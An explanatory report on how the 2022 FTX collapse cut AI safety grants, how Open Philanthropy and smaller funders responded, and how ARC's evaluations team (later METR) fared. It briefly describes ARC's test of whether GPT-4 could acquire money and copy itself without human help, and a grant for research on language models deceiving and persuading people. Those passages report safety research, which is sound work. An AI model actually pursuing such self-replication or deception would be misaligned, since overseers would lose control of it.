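# What the 2022 FTX Future Fund collapse shows about AI safety's dependence on funding

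## The Future Fund's AI grants and how they stopped

The FTX Future Fund was a philanthropic fund that paid for projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It opened in late February 2022 and closed that November, when FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange its money came from, went bankrupt. One of its causes was AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. A few private donors provided much of the field's money at the time. The largest was Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), which mainly spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

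The Future Fund's money stopped within a week. Some grantees had already spent theirs, some had it in the bank, and others had only been promised it. We can't observe what would have happened without FTX, so the best way to judge whether the grants caused the work or only sped up work that would have gone ahead anyway is to see which projects continued after losing their money. Other changes in AI during the same months could also have affected whether they continued.

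### Who ran the fund and how it chose

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, paid for most of the Future Fund. He had gone into finance to "earn to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate the earnings. The idea comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh also made major contributions, according to the FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022).

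Nick Beckstead, who had earlier made grants at Open Philanthropy, was chief executive. The rest of the team at launch was Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who co-founded effective altruism. Avital Balwit joined by June. They planned to distribute at least $100 million in 2022 and thought they could in principle distribute up to $1 billion. Four or five people could not give away that much by reviewing proposals one at a time, so their main goal for the year was to test ways of giving that would scale, and they ended up with three channels.

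The Future Fund's regranting program let outsiders choose grants. The team gave each regrantor a budget, typically between $250,000 and a few million dollars, and had invited 21 people by launch day (Aschenbrenner and Beckstead, 2022, *The Future Fund's Regranting Program*). By early April there were more than 100 regrantors, and about 60 other people could recommend grants but had no budget. Regrantors recommended promising people and projects, staff screened each recommendation for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and approval usually came within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors for this work, and part of their pay depended on whether the fund itself later backed projects they had funded first.

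The open call was more conventional. Anyone could apply between 28 February and 21 March 2022, and the fund accepted 69 of more than 1,700 applications, about 4%. The staff had hoped that sympathetic founders from outside their circle would propose new projects, but by their own account few did.

Staff also made grants on their own initiative, and most of the money went out this way. By June they had made 25 such grants and investments worth about $73 million, including $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, another grantmaker.

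### How much went to AI

The only full accounts come from the fund's own staff. In *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) counted 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, and sorted them by cause and funding channel. They rounded the sums, so the columns do not add up exactly.

| Channel | All causes | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Regrants | 168 grants, $31M | 60 grants, $11M |
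| Open call | 69 grants, $26M | 15 grants, $5M |
| Staff-chosen | 25 grants, $73M | 1 grant, $5M |
| Total | 262 grants, $132M | 76 grants, $20M |

AI accounted for 29% of the grants but only 15% of the money. More than half of the AI money went through regrantors, who handled less than a quarter of the fund's money overall. One regrant of $5 million went to Ought, a non-profit research lab that was building a research assistant, and the only AI grant chosen by staff was about as large. Together, those two grants made up roughly half of what the fund had given to AI by June. The other 59 AI regrants averaged about $100,000 each, and many funded one person for a few months.

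The figures for the period after June are less solid. Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (last updated January 2025) estimates from the fund's grants database that the fund had given about $32 million to AI safety by the start of August 2022. McAleese left out later grants because many had to be returned in the bankruptcy, and he warned that even $32 million could be too high if the fund never paid some of the grants he counted. Kahn (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* for Fortune, wrote that the fund reported awarding $160 million across all causes by 1 September. The EA Forum's *Future Fund* topic page lists grants worth "around $100 million" for the fund's whole life. The higher total may count grants that were awarded but never paid, though the topic page doesn't confirm this.

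*How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*, an item in a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a much larger figure, a New York Times count of more than $530 million that FTX had given or promised to over 70 AI-related organisations. Of that, $500 million was an investment in Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Bankman-Fried and his associates used money from the exchange and received shares in return, so it was not a grant. Without it, the total is about $30 million, close to McAleese's figure.

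### The ten largest AI grants on the public list

The fund published its grants on its website, which is gone, but copies survive. A copy from late July 2022 has 112 entries. These are the ten largest whose descriptions list AI safety or AI policy as a purpose.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ought | $5,000,000 | Building Elicit, a research assistant based on a language model |
| Lionel Levine, Cornell University | $1,500,000 | Theoretical research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) |
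| Federation of American Scientists | $1,000,000 | A researcher and an assistant for three years, on high-skill immigration and AI policy |
| Anca Dragan, UC Berkeley | $800,000 | Algorithms that learn underlying human values by interacting with people |
| Sergey Levine, UC Berkeley | $600,000 | Whether language models combined with reinforcement learning could deceive and persuade people |
| ML Safety Scholars Program | $490,000 | A nine-week summer course in machine learning and safety for up to 100 students |
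| Gabriel Recchia, University of Cambridge | $380,000 | Training GPT-3 models to find flaws in other models' arguments, and testing whether that helps non-experts |
| Olle Häggström, Chalmers University of Technology | $380,000 | Research, outreach and policy work on existential risk and AI |
| Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience | $320,000 | Finding academics who can work on AI safety, and policy on biological risk |
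| Brian Christian | $300,000 | Finishing a book on human values and what they mean for alignment |

The ten entries total about $10.8 million, nearly half of it for Ought. Five are for university researchers and total about $3.7 million. The third and ninth entries are only partly about AI. Without them, the list would include AI Safety Camp, a training programme for new researchers ($290,000), and Daniel Brown of the University of Utah, who works on value alignment ($280,000).

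The list is incomplete. Only around 35 of its entries concern AI, worth about $14 million, whereas the staff had counted 76 AI grants worth $20 million a month earlier. Small grants to individuals probably make up much of the difference in number. Much of the difference in money is the staff-chosen grant of about $5 million, which matches no entry on the list. McAleese's $32 million is more than twice the total for these entries, so he presumably used a later copy of the list or a broader definition of AI safety. The list also changed over time. A reader of the launch announcement pointed out that a $470,000 grant to the charity incubator Charity Entrepreneurship, still visible on 31 August, had since disappeared from the page.

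### The week it stopped

Early in November 2022 FTX's customers began withdrawing their deposits in large numbers, and on 8 November the exchange stopped paying them out. The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. (Kahn put the resignation on Friday the 11th as well. The resignation statement has only "earlier today", and a late post from California could easily fall on either date.)

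All five members of the team signed the statement. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business that had paid for the grants. They thought many committed grants would probably go unhonoured. They gave grantees an email address and offered to answer questions in a personal capacity, but they could do little more because they no longer worked at the fund and had no say over the money. The estate, meaning the bankrupt FTX companies under their new management, now controlled the money and had to collect assets for customers and creditors.

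The collapse also cut short the fund's attempt to find out whether its methods worked. It came a few weeks after the planned end of the regranting trial, which was due to run until the end of September or into October, with a systematic review to follow. The staff had partly randomised who got a regranting budget and who could only recommend grants, which would have allowed a fair comparison of the two.

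### Four ways to be exposed

The label "funded by FTX" leaves out most of what mattered to a project in November 2022. FTX's share of a project's yearly income is a useful measure of exposure, but two projects with the same share could be in very different trouble depending on where the money was.

Some grantees had already received and spent their money. The fund had supported ML Safety Scholars, a summer course, and had made more than 20 grants of between $3,000 and $20,000 for university students to spend the summer on research, mostly in AI safety. This work was finished by November. At most, these grantees had to worry that the FTX estate might try to claw back the money. Their cases cannot show whether the work needed the funding, because nobody withdrew it before the work was done.

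Others had been paid and still held the money. These were most likely people with long grants. One grant of $100,000, for example, was meant to pay for research assistants for a doctoral student in AI safety at Columbia over three years. If the fund paid such a grant up front, most of the money was still unspent when the bankruptcy began, and the grantee had to choose between spending it, holding it in case the estate asked for it, and giving it back. The public list gives amounts but not payment dates, so the list alone doesn't show how many people faced that choice.

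A promised grant is one that the fund had approved but not paid, or had paid only in part. The clearest example comes from outside AI. ProPublica, the investigative news organisation, had a $5 million grant for reporting on pandemics from Building a Stronger Future, a separate foundation that Bankman-Fried had set up with his brother. It received the first instalment in February 2022, and Kahn reported that the instalments due in April 2023 and April 2024 were on hold. ProPublica's managers told staff that they would find the money elsewhere. A small group that had hired people because of a promised grant might have no other donor to turn to. For a promised grant, the question is whether another donor provided replacement funding.

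By far the largest category was money that people hoped for, which appears on no list. By mid-June, regrantors had used about $31 million of the more than $100 million set aside for them. The staff had another $25 million of grants that they thought they would probably make soon. Follow-up grants were built into the way the fund paid its regrantors, so a person with six months of salary had some reason to expect more. There was also talk of up to $1 billion a year. People hoping for this money had no contract for it, but they could still turn down a job, or start an organisation with a short runway, because they expected the fund to be there.

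A project could be in several of these positions at once, with last year's money spent, this year's in the bank and next year's agreed by email. An announced grant might also not leave its recipient exposed. Early coverage named Our World in Data, a website that publishes research and data on global problems, as the recipient of a $7.5 million pledge. Its founder, Max Roser, told Kahn that the trustees had turned the offer down after due diligence and that no money had arrived.

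### What the outcomes could show

The counterfactual of a grant is what would have happened without it. No one can observe that directly, so researchers look for a natural experiment, which is an event outside their control that changes one condition for some groups but not others. They can then compare how the groups fared. A scholarship office running out of money halfway down an alphabetical list of applicants would be a good natural experiment, because a student's surname has nothing to do with their ability.

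The FTX collapse resembles a natural experiment in some ways. The exchange failed for reasons unrelated to the merit of anyone's alignment research, and its failure took money from some AI safety projects but did not directly affect others, such as those funded by Open Philanthropy. If funding drove the work, projects that lost their FTX money and found no replacement should have ended, their staff should have left for other jobs, and no one else should have taken up their topics. Groups that got more of their income from FTX should also have fared worse, so one that got 80% should have done much worse than one that got 10%.

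If the Future Fund's money only accelerated the work, most of the same projects should have continued in some form, though later, smaller, or inside a university or a larger organisation. Where a project did fold, somebody else would have done something close to it within a year or two. A project's exposure to the fund would then explain the size of the delay but little about whether the work got done.

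Both predictions need care, because losing a grant is different from never having had one. Suppose a regrant paid for a new organisation's first six months, and the organisation survived the collapse on other money. Its survival would be weak support for the accelerating view, because the grant may be the only reason the organisation still existed in November. The public list of grants includes $95,000 for "the creation of an AI Safety organization", Apart Research. The need for a grant like that depends on whether the founders would have started without it, and what happened to them after the bankruptcy is little evidence of that. The collapse is a much better test of a grantee's need for the next payment than of its need for the first.

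When another donor steps in, a project's survival shows only that FTX's money was replaceable, not that the project could do without funding. Even if one or two remaining donors rescued every abandoned project, the field might still depend entirely on those donors. Only the projects that nobody rescued can show whether work continues without funding, and they are a skewed sample because donors tend to pass over the projects that look weakest.

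Projects funded by Open Philanthropy are also an imperfect comparison group. They lost no FTX money, but from November 2022 they were competing for grants with everyone who had. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, nineteen days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Interest in AI then rose sharply, as did the number of people who wanted to work on its risks or fund that work, so a project that found new backers in 2023 might have found none without that rise.

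In the June update, before the collapse, Beckstead and colleagues wrote that they had expected the best staff-chosen grants to "largely get funded anyway", and that experience had been fairly consistent with this. But most regrants seemed to be opportunities they would not otherwise have known about. Their best example was Braden Leach, a law student with a deadline to answer a law firm's offer. A regrantor who liked his paper on the Biological Weapons Convention recommended a grant, the fund approved it within 24 hours, and he went into biosecurity instead.

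These are the judgements of people assessing their own programme after four months, and another fund might have heard of projects that the Future Fund's staff had not. Still, they imply a prediction that can be checked against the outcomes. Established groups whose grants any large donor would have considered should mostly have survived, and the losses should fall on the small regrants and on people new to the field. In AI, that covers many grants but not much money, and these projects can end without anyone writing about it. There would be no announcement when a student went back to an ordinary job in 2023, or when the fund closed before an applicant could ask it for money.

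## How other funders responded

Open Philanthropy was the obvious place for the Future Fund's grantees to seek new money in November 2022. It already worked on the same causes, had far more money than any other remaining donor, and had none of it in FTX. But its assets lost almost half their value over 2022, and it was about to receive requests from all the grantees who had lost their Future Fund support. That month, its staff paused most new grants in the areas the Future Fund had supported and invited the Future Fund's grantees to apply for replacement funding.

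### The pause

By 13 November Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had announced that it was pausing most new commitments on AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community, areas it called "longtermist" because they are mainly about the long-run future. He expected the pause to last about a month. He wrote that with a large funder gone, his staff would have more proposals to choose from, so they would have to fund a smaller share and perhaps make smaller grants. He didn't yet know whether that meant dropping many projects or only a few.

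Open Philanthropy made many exceptions to its pause. It honoured its existing commitments and kept paying core grantees where a gap would have caused serious disruption. Staff could still make urgent grants, especially small ones, that looked very likely to meet any new standard. Calls for applications stayed open, but staff would not assess most applications until the pause ended. The pause therefore delayed newcomers with new ideas more than established grantees, whose funding was fairly safe.

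Readers of the announcement disagreed about how much weight to give FTX's choices. One suggested asking the former Future Fund team which of their grants they were most enthusiastic about and planning to fund those, because a good deal of judgement had already gone into choosing them. Another thought the weakest fifth of FTX's projects probably shouldn't continue, and that three months of money to help people move on would be better than another year of support. Open Philanthropy's staff decided to judge the grants for themselves.

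### How Open Philanthropy set its new bar

The pause ended around the start of 2023. In Open Philanthropy's *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, published on 30 January, Karnofsky explained what had replaced it. He wrote that the ideal method would be to estimate how much good each grant does per dollar and compare it with the worst grant Open Philanthropy would ever make. He had seen several attempts at this but didn't trust any of them enough to act on, so he and his colleagues ranked grants instead.

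Open Philanthropy ranked nearly all the longtermist grants it had made in the previous 18 months, along with a number of grants from FTX-linked funders. Each team lead ranked their own team's grants by asking, for any two, which they would make if they could make only one. Karnofsky merged the lists and mostly deferred to the team leads. They split some grants into parts, because the first million dollars can do much more for a project than the second.

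Next they worked out a yearly budget that would use up the available money over 20 to 50 years. They assumed that longtermist work would get 30–50% of everything Open Philanthropy had to give, compared with about 30% up to then. If capital earns a real return *r* each year, the share of the starting sum that can be spent annually for *n* years is *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*). At a 5% return, that is about 8% for 20 years and 5.5% for 50 years, or $80 million and $55 million a year on a billion dollars. Planning for 50 years instead of 20 therefore reduces the yearly budget by only about a third.

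Finally they divided the ranked list into tiers, with the best grants in tier 1, and added up the cost of funding everything down to each tier. They used what Karnofsky called "a heavy dose of intuition" in deciding to fund everything in tiers 1 to 4. Tier 5 grants could also get money if they took little time to investigate, but staff were to be wary of implying that the support would last.

About 40% of the money Open Philanthropy had given to longtermist causes over those 18 months would have qualified for tier 4 or better, and about 70% for tier 5 or better. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55% would have met the new standard. He stressed that the other 45% had not gone to bad grants. The standard had risen because other funding had disappeared and more people had fundable projects. He still expected total longtermist spending to stay flat or increase.

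These are shares of dollars, so a few large grants can change them a lot. One reader counted 142 longtermist grants since July 2021, worth about $235 million, and the ten largest made up more than half of that. The share of grantees below the line could therefore have been quite different from 45%. Another reader asked whether individuals had fared worse than organisations, which would have been useful to people who had lost small regrants, but Karnofsky's figures don't cover the two separately.

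### The missing figure for FTX's grants

Karnofsky and his colleagues had ranked some of the FTX grants, but he left them out of his percentages because he thought a figure for Open Philanthropy alone would be easier to interpret. This is unfortunate, because the share of FTX grants that reached tier 4 would be a fairly direct estimate of how many of them a second funder would have made. The people ranking them knew the field, had money to give, and used the same scale for their own grants.

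Several readers asked for the full list of grantees' tiers. Others replied that publishing it would sort organisations into first and second class based on single grants, and that grantees would want to dispute their tiers. People from Lightcone Infrastructure and Rethink Priorities said they were happy for their tiers to be public. Open Philanthropy apparently didn't tell grantees their tiers even in private.

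The 55% is a poor estimate for FTX's grants. Many of them were small regrants to people whom a larger funder might never have considered. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, also wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024) that Open Philanthropy wanted to avoid the "rashness and profligacy" of some grantmaking in FTX's time. Both points suggest a lower share for FTX, at least among the regrants. The best staff-chosen grants, which the Future Fund's own team had expected others to fund, probably did better.

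Even if the missing figure were available, it would probably be too optimistic, because a ranking assumes the second funder would have heard of every project on the list.

The new bar was also a choice about when to spend. Karnofsky wrote that spending could roughly double before it would be on pace to exhaust the capital in about 20 years. Some readers argued that this was much too slow, because it made little sense to plan for steady AI safety grants over 50 years if very powerful AI might arrive within 20. Open Philanthropy replied that money might be more useful in a later "crunch time", when the situation was clearer, and that the grants just below the bar didn't look good enough to justify spending faster. Projects missed the bar in early 2023 because the one large donor left thought it could do more good with the money later, not because the money had run out.

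FTX had also affected Open Philanthropy's standards before the collapse. Open Philanthropy had made a grant to pay for Wytham Abbey, an event venue in Oxford, when FTX was making huge commitments. Berger wrote that these commitments had made resources look more abundant and lowered Open Philanthropy's bar for grants. After the collapse the grant would no longer have qualified, and Open Philanthropy later asked the venue's owner to sell the building. Projects that took no FTX money may therefore still have owed their funding partly to FTX, which makes them a weaker comparison group for FTX's grantees.

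### Separating FTX from Meta's share price

Much of Open Philanthropy's money came from Moskovitz's shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, and those shares fell steeply in 2022. Berger said Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by roughly half that year, with much of the drop due to Meta but "by no means all". In November, Karnofsky cited falling markets as a separate reason for a higher funding bar, alongside FTX and the growth of the longtermist community. Any of these could have led Open Philanthropy to turn down a project in 2023.

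The market losses came before FTX's collapse, which helps to separate the effects of the two. At the start of 2022, Open Philanthropy planned to roughly double its giving from about $400 million in 2021. It changed course midway through the year, months before FTX failed, and ended up recommending a little over $650 million. According to Berger, in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, the change led his staff to adjust their bar for global health and wellbeing. They cut the amount tentatively set aside for charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates charities mostly in global health, from $500 million to $350 million. Longtermist grants increased significantly that year. The November pause, by contrast, covered the longtermist areas but not global health.

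On this evidence, Meta's fall mainly hurt global health, while FTX's collapse mainly hurt the causes the Future Fund had also supported. Berger's explanation is that global health grants tend to be about equally cost-effective, so raising the funding bar slightly rules out many of them. Grants to reduce catastrophic risks vary much more, so the same rise rules out fewer.

Berger also argued that the loss of FTX mattered so much to the catastrophic-risk side because it cut the future funding Open Philanthropy expected for the field by more than half. Before the collapse, Open Philanthropy had predicted, "very wrongly, in hindsight", that the Future Fund would eventually give tens of billions of dollars. Where they lack data, Berger and his colleagues assume that returns are logarithmic, so the value of spending *x* dollars grows like log *x* and the value of the next dollar is proportional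 to 1/*x*. If *x* halves, the next dollar is worth twice as much. On that assumption, the collapse more than doubled what an extra dollar could achieve, and a grant had to be correspondingly better to be worth making. But the assumption is a rule of thumb, and most of the tens of billions had only been forecast.

Later events also suggest that FTX's collapse, more than the fall in Meta's shares, led Open Philanthropy to raise its funding bar for catastrophic risks. By March 2024 its assets had recovered about half of their losses, but it had kept the higher bar. If Meta's shares had been the main reason, the bar should have come down a little. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Berger estimated that the number of fundable projects had been growing by around 50% a year, which would also have kept the bar high.

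No one can say how much of the 45% each cause accounts for, because Karnofsky's budget started from the capital Open Philanthropy had left at the end of 2022, which already reflected the market losses.

### What the rescue programme did

In November, Open Philanthropy invited FTX's grantees to apply for funding in a post titled *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*. The invitation was for people whose committed money had never arrived, people who had received money but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors or depositors, and anyone else the collapse had disrupted. Staff explained in the comments that this included organisations that didn't want to pay salaries with money the estate might claw back. Grantees with enough cash for several months could also apply.

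Applicants had to meet the same standard as everyone else, and that standard was rising. The staff warned that "possibly a sizeable fraction" of applications would fail, though they promised to take the benefits of stability and continuity into account. They aimed to answer within six weeks, and sooner in urgent cases.

Open Philanthropy's *Application form for grantees impacted by recent events* covered only funding gaps left by FTX, and people with new ideas had to apply elsewhere. According to one applicant, people had to attach what they had already sent to the Future Fund and write nothing new. In those cases, Open Philanthropy was reviewing a proposal that the Future Fund had approved a few months earlier. The acceptance rate would therefore be strong evidence of whether the grants depended on FTX, even allowing for the higher bar and the people who never applied. Open Philanthropy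 doesn't seem to have published it. Five months later, a reader asked how many grants the programme had made, if any, and apparently got no answer.

Open Philanthropy published only one subtotal, $753,162 for the "career transition plans" of a number of individual grantees, which it last updated in March 2024. Those plans could have meant finishing a move into the field that FTX had been paying for, or finding something else to do. Grants to organisations have their own pages, so the full cost of the rescue is spread across them. For example, one page records $350,000 over three years to the University of Maryland for Tom Goldstein's research on how neural networks generalise (how well they handle cases they didn't see in training), a grant that Open Philanthropy labelled as a result of the call.

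Some grantees wanted Open Philanthropy to promise to cover any clawbacks instead of giving them new grants. They could then spend the FTX money they already had, and the promise might never cost anything. Open Philanthropy's staff said they didn't expect to offer this. One commenter pointed out that creditors have more reason to sue, and less reason to settle, when they know a rich funder will pay. But replacing the money was expensive too. If a researcher left $100,000 from FTX unspent, a second $100,000 only paid for the work the first would have covered.

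Ajeya Cotra handled the technical AI safety cases. She had just moved from research to grantmaking, and in Open Philanthropy's *New roles on my team* (October 2023) she recalled working full-time on "bailout grants" until about late January. Most of her applicants were academics with their own research groups, and few were new organisations from the effective altruism community.

Cotra estimated that Open Philanthropy had recommended around $25 million for technical AI safety in 2022 and that she had recommended a similar amount so far in 2023. Both figures were well above those of earlier years. But Open Philanthropy was not spending much more in 2023 than in 2022, and the Future Fund had stopped making AI grants, which had totaled about $20 million by June 2022. Unless other donors gave a lot more, the field had less money in 2023 than in 2022. The comparison is rough because the Future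 Fund's figure includes AI policy and Cotra's doesn't.

Cotra thought that her team could "pretty readily double or more" its grants if it had more people. Luke Muehlhauser, who led the grants on AI governance, said that month in Open Philanthropy's *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, that his team was constantly turning down opportunities because nobody had time for them. The Future Fund had used regrantors to get round this problem, and Open Philanthropy had no equivalent for AI. Some projects that went unfunded in 2023 may not have been read carefully, so their lack of funding is weak evidence about their quality or how much money the field had.

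Funding for AI safety recovered, but too late for anyone who had needed a salary in January 2023. After ChatGPT made the subject far more prominent, Open Philanthropy gave $40 million to technical AI safety in 2024 and was on track to give more than $130 million in 2025.

### The smaller funds

Open Philanthropy asked to hear from other donors who wanted to help, but could only reply to those who might give more than $250,000. On 13 November, Nonlinear, a small organisation that supports AI safety projects, offered Future Fund grantees bridge grants of less than $10,000, with a form that took under ten minutes. It took the idea from Fast Grants, which had funded Covid research quickly in 2020. The money came from Nonlinear's staff and from people who were earning to give. Nonlinear did not use Future Fund money for the grants because it was undecided about whether spending it was legal or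 ethical.

A grant of that size might cover a month or two of someone's rent and food. Nonlinear described its budget as small and doesn't seem to have said how much it paid out. When it closed the scheme, it sent people to Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. There is little sign that Tallinn's fund ran a special programme for FTX grantees, so they probably competed in its ordinary rounds.

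The closest substitute for the Future Fund's small regrants was the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports many individual researchers and students. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, who ran it, reported that they recommended $13.0 million in grants between January 2022 and April 2023 and paid 327 of them, at an average of about $37,000. They accepted half of the applications they considered in full, or 37% including those they rejected at first glance. Their report covers ten months before the collapse and less than six after it, so the overall rate can't show whether grants became harder to get.

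The Long-Term Future Fund was too small to fill the gap. It was recommending about $800,000 a month across all its causes, while the Future Fund had given about $5 million a month to AI alone in its first four months. By the end of August 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund was describing itself as "unusually funding-constrained".

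## The Alignment Research Center and its model evaluations team

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) stood to lose $1.25 million when FTX failed, far more than the Long-Term Future Fund or Nonlinear could have replaced. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, founded ARC in 2021 as a non-profit for theoretical work on alignment. In 2022 it also started a team to run evaluations, which are tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do, especially where it could be dangerous. That team is now METR, a separate organisation and one of the best-known evaluators of AI models. The records suggest that FTX's money made little difference to this team, so METR's work is not strong evidence that the money caused important work.

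### The grant ARC gave back

The grant came from the FTX Foundation, the charity that the Future Fund belonged to. In *Funding from FTX*, a statement from the weeks after the bankruptcy, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote that the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. ARC planned to set aside $1.25 million and return it once it knew how to do so responsibly, but said it might reconsider if something unexpected happened, such as FTX's customers getting all their money back. By 2024 ARC had returned the grant to the estate, minus its legal and administrative costs.

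The staff called the decision "particularly straightforward" because ARC hadn't spent most of the money and had other supporters who were happy to fill the gap. They thought the moral question was harder for organisations that had worse prospects of raising more money and had already spent their grants, especially on projects they wouldn't have done without FTX. This suggests the staff didn't think ARC's own work depended on FTX, though they didn't say so outright.

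If "most" of the grant was unspent, ARC could have spent up to about $600,000 of it. ARC promised to return the full grant, so it would have had to replace whatever it had spent with other income. It could afford to, since it took in about $4.5 million in 2022 and spent $1.4 million, according to Give Freely and Intellispect, two websites that republish American charities' tax data. It had eight employees that December. FTX's grant was 28% of ARC's income for the year if its accountants included the grant in the $4.5 million, and 22% if they didn't.

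ARC ended 2022 with $4.7 million in assets. Without the FTX money it had about $3.5 million, enough for two and a half years at its 2022 rate of spending. But its spending had been roughly tripling every year, and at that pace the $3.5 million would have lasted about ten months. Some of the $3.5 million may also have been grants promised but not yet paid, which American charities usually count as assets. ARC was in no immediate danger in November 2022, but it needed new money in 2023 to keep growing.

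### Who filled the gap

The obvious replacement for the money ARC was giving up is an Open Philanthropy grant of exactly the same amount, $1,250,000 over two years for general support. Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, dates the award to November 2022 in *Alignment Research Center* (2022). Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist grants that same month.

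The match may still be a coincidence. Open Philanthropy's description of the grant doesn't mention FTX, although it did label Tom Goldstein's grant as a result of its rescue programme. It had also supported ARC in March 2022, so the November grant could have been an ordinary renewal, perhaps agreed before the exchange failed. If FTX's grant was meant to last one year, Open Philanthropy's was worth half as much per year. The money may have arrived later too, since Granted AI, which also compiles foundations' filings, lists a Good Ventures grant of about $1.3 million to ARC under 2023.

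Jaan Tallinn was the other supporter. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists a grant of $2,179,000 from him to ARC in its round for the second half of 2022. It was larger than the FTX grant and was also for general support. The fund's records don't include the month, so Tallinn may have decided on the grant before or after the bankruptcy. If he decided before, it wasn't a replacement for the FTX money, but it would help explain why ARC's staff were so relaxed about giving that money up.

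The largest grant came in the fund's next round and was specifically for the evaluations team. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) and the fund's table of all its past grants both list it as $3,247,000. McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives $325,000, but the only grant of that size in the announcement went to a Norwegian policy centre. McAleese may have copied the wrong row or dropped a zero from $3,250,000.

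The donors' records also support the higher figure. The round had two funders, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology. The Future of Life Institute's *Alignment Research Center* (2023) puts its share at $1,401,000. Tallinn listed his gifts for the year in *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview* (jaan, 2024), and a reader who sorted them found $1,846,000 for the team. The two sums total exactly $3,247,000. The announcement had warned that some recommended grants might never happen, but Tallinn's share seems to have arrived. Cause IQ, another site that compiles charities' filings, lists a $1,846,000 grant to ARC through Founders Pledge, a charity that passes on donors' money.

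| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Open Philanthropy | Probably $265,000 | General support |
| 2022 | FTX Foundation | $1,250,000, since returned | Not stated |
| Second half of 2022 | Jaan Tallinn | $2,179,000 | General support |
| November 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $1,250,000 over two years | General support |
| First half of 2023 | Jaan Tallinn | $1,846,000 | Evaluations team |
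| First half of 2023 | Future of Life Institute | $1,401,000 | Evaluations team |
| August 2023 | Longtermism Fund (2023) | $220,000 | The evaluations team's work on AI governance |

The grants from November 2022 onwards total about $4.7 million, almost four times what FTX had given. ARC probably received more, because Cause IQ lists its total revenue for 2023 as $10.0 million, over twice the 2022 figure.

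Much of the new money also came from cryptocurrency. The Future of Life Institute received a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million in 2021, by McAleese's account. Tallinn ties the minimum he gives each year to the price of ether, the Ethereum network's currency. For 2023 he committed to give at least 20,000 times ether's lowest price that year, or $23.8 million, and he gave $44 million. As far as anyone has reported, neither donor kept its money in FTX, but a longer slump in cryptocurrency prices could have made both poorer just as FTX's grantees needed help.

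Tallinn and the institute chose their grants through a process similar to the Future Fund's regranting. Six recommenders separately estimated how much good each additional dollar would do for each applicant, and an algorithm let them take turns allocating money. The funders weighted the recommenders and could adjust the results. The process favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about, so the evaluations team didn't need everyone's approval. The team received the largest grant of the round, about a sixth of the total. Olle Häggström, one of the three recommenders who made their names public, was on the Future Fund's list of grantees.

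### The team's first two years

Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 to start the evaluations team at ARC, according to PrivacyTools' copy of the Wikipedia article on the team. METR calls 2023 its "first full year of operation", which also puts its start in 2022.

The team's first well-known job was to test GPT-4 for OpenAI. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. ARC had access to early versions for some of that time, and FTX went bankrupt about three months after training finished. OpenAI described the tests in GPT-4's system card, the safety document it published with the model. ARC tested whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself without human help. The researchers connected it to a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate tasks to copies of itself. They then checked whether this program, running on a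 cloud server with a small amount of money, could make more money and set up further copies.

ARC found that the versions of GPT-4 it tested were ineffective at replicating autonomously. The result was preliminary, because ARC couldn't fine-tune the model (train it further on the tasks) and never had the final version. Another $1.25 million wouldn't have removed these limits, since both came from the access OpenAI gave.

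The money meant for evaluations came after this work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had just announced its grants when Austin (2023) wrote *Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 H1 recs* on 30 April, about six weeks after GPT-4's release. That summer the team published its first public report, on how to assess whether AI agents can acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new obstacles. By then it had public partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic to evaluate their models, according to Barnes's *ARC Evals new report*. In September it described the basic components of responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies commit to particular safeguards once their models reach certain capabilities. The Future of Life Institute had listed metrics "that labs can make commitments around" among the aims of its grant.

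On 4 December 2023 the team announced that it was leaving ARC to become an independent non-profit called METR. In 2024 METR took in $13.6 million and spent $8.2 million, according to tax filing data on ProPublica's page *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. Its spending that year was about six times what the whole of ARC had spent in 2022. METR was still "investing heavily in hiring" according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

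FTX's failure doesn't seem to have delayed the team's work. The team still tested GPT-4, and within thirteen months of the bankruptcy it had published its first report, worked on policy and become independent. It doesn't seem to have needed emergency money either. The Survival and Flourishing Fund can give applicants an advance, called a speculation grant, before a round is complete. Its announcement lists advances for several other applicants in the 2023 round, including $170,000 for FAR AI, another AI safety non-profit, but none for the evaluations team.

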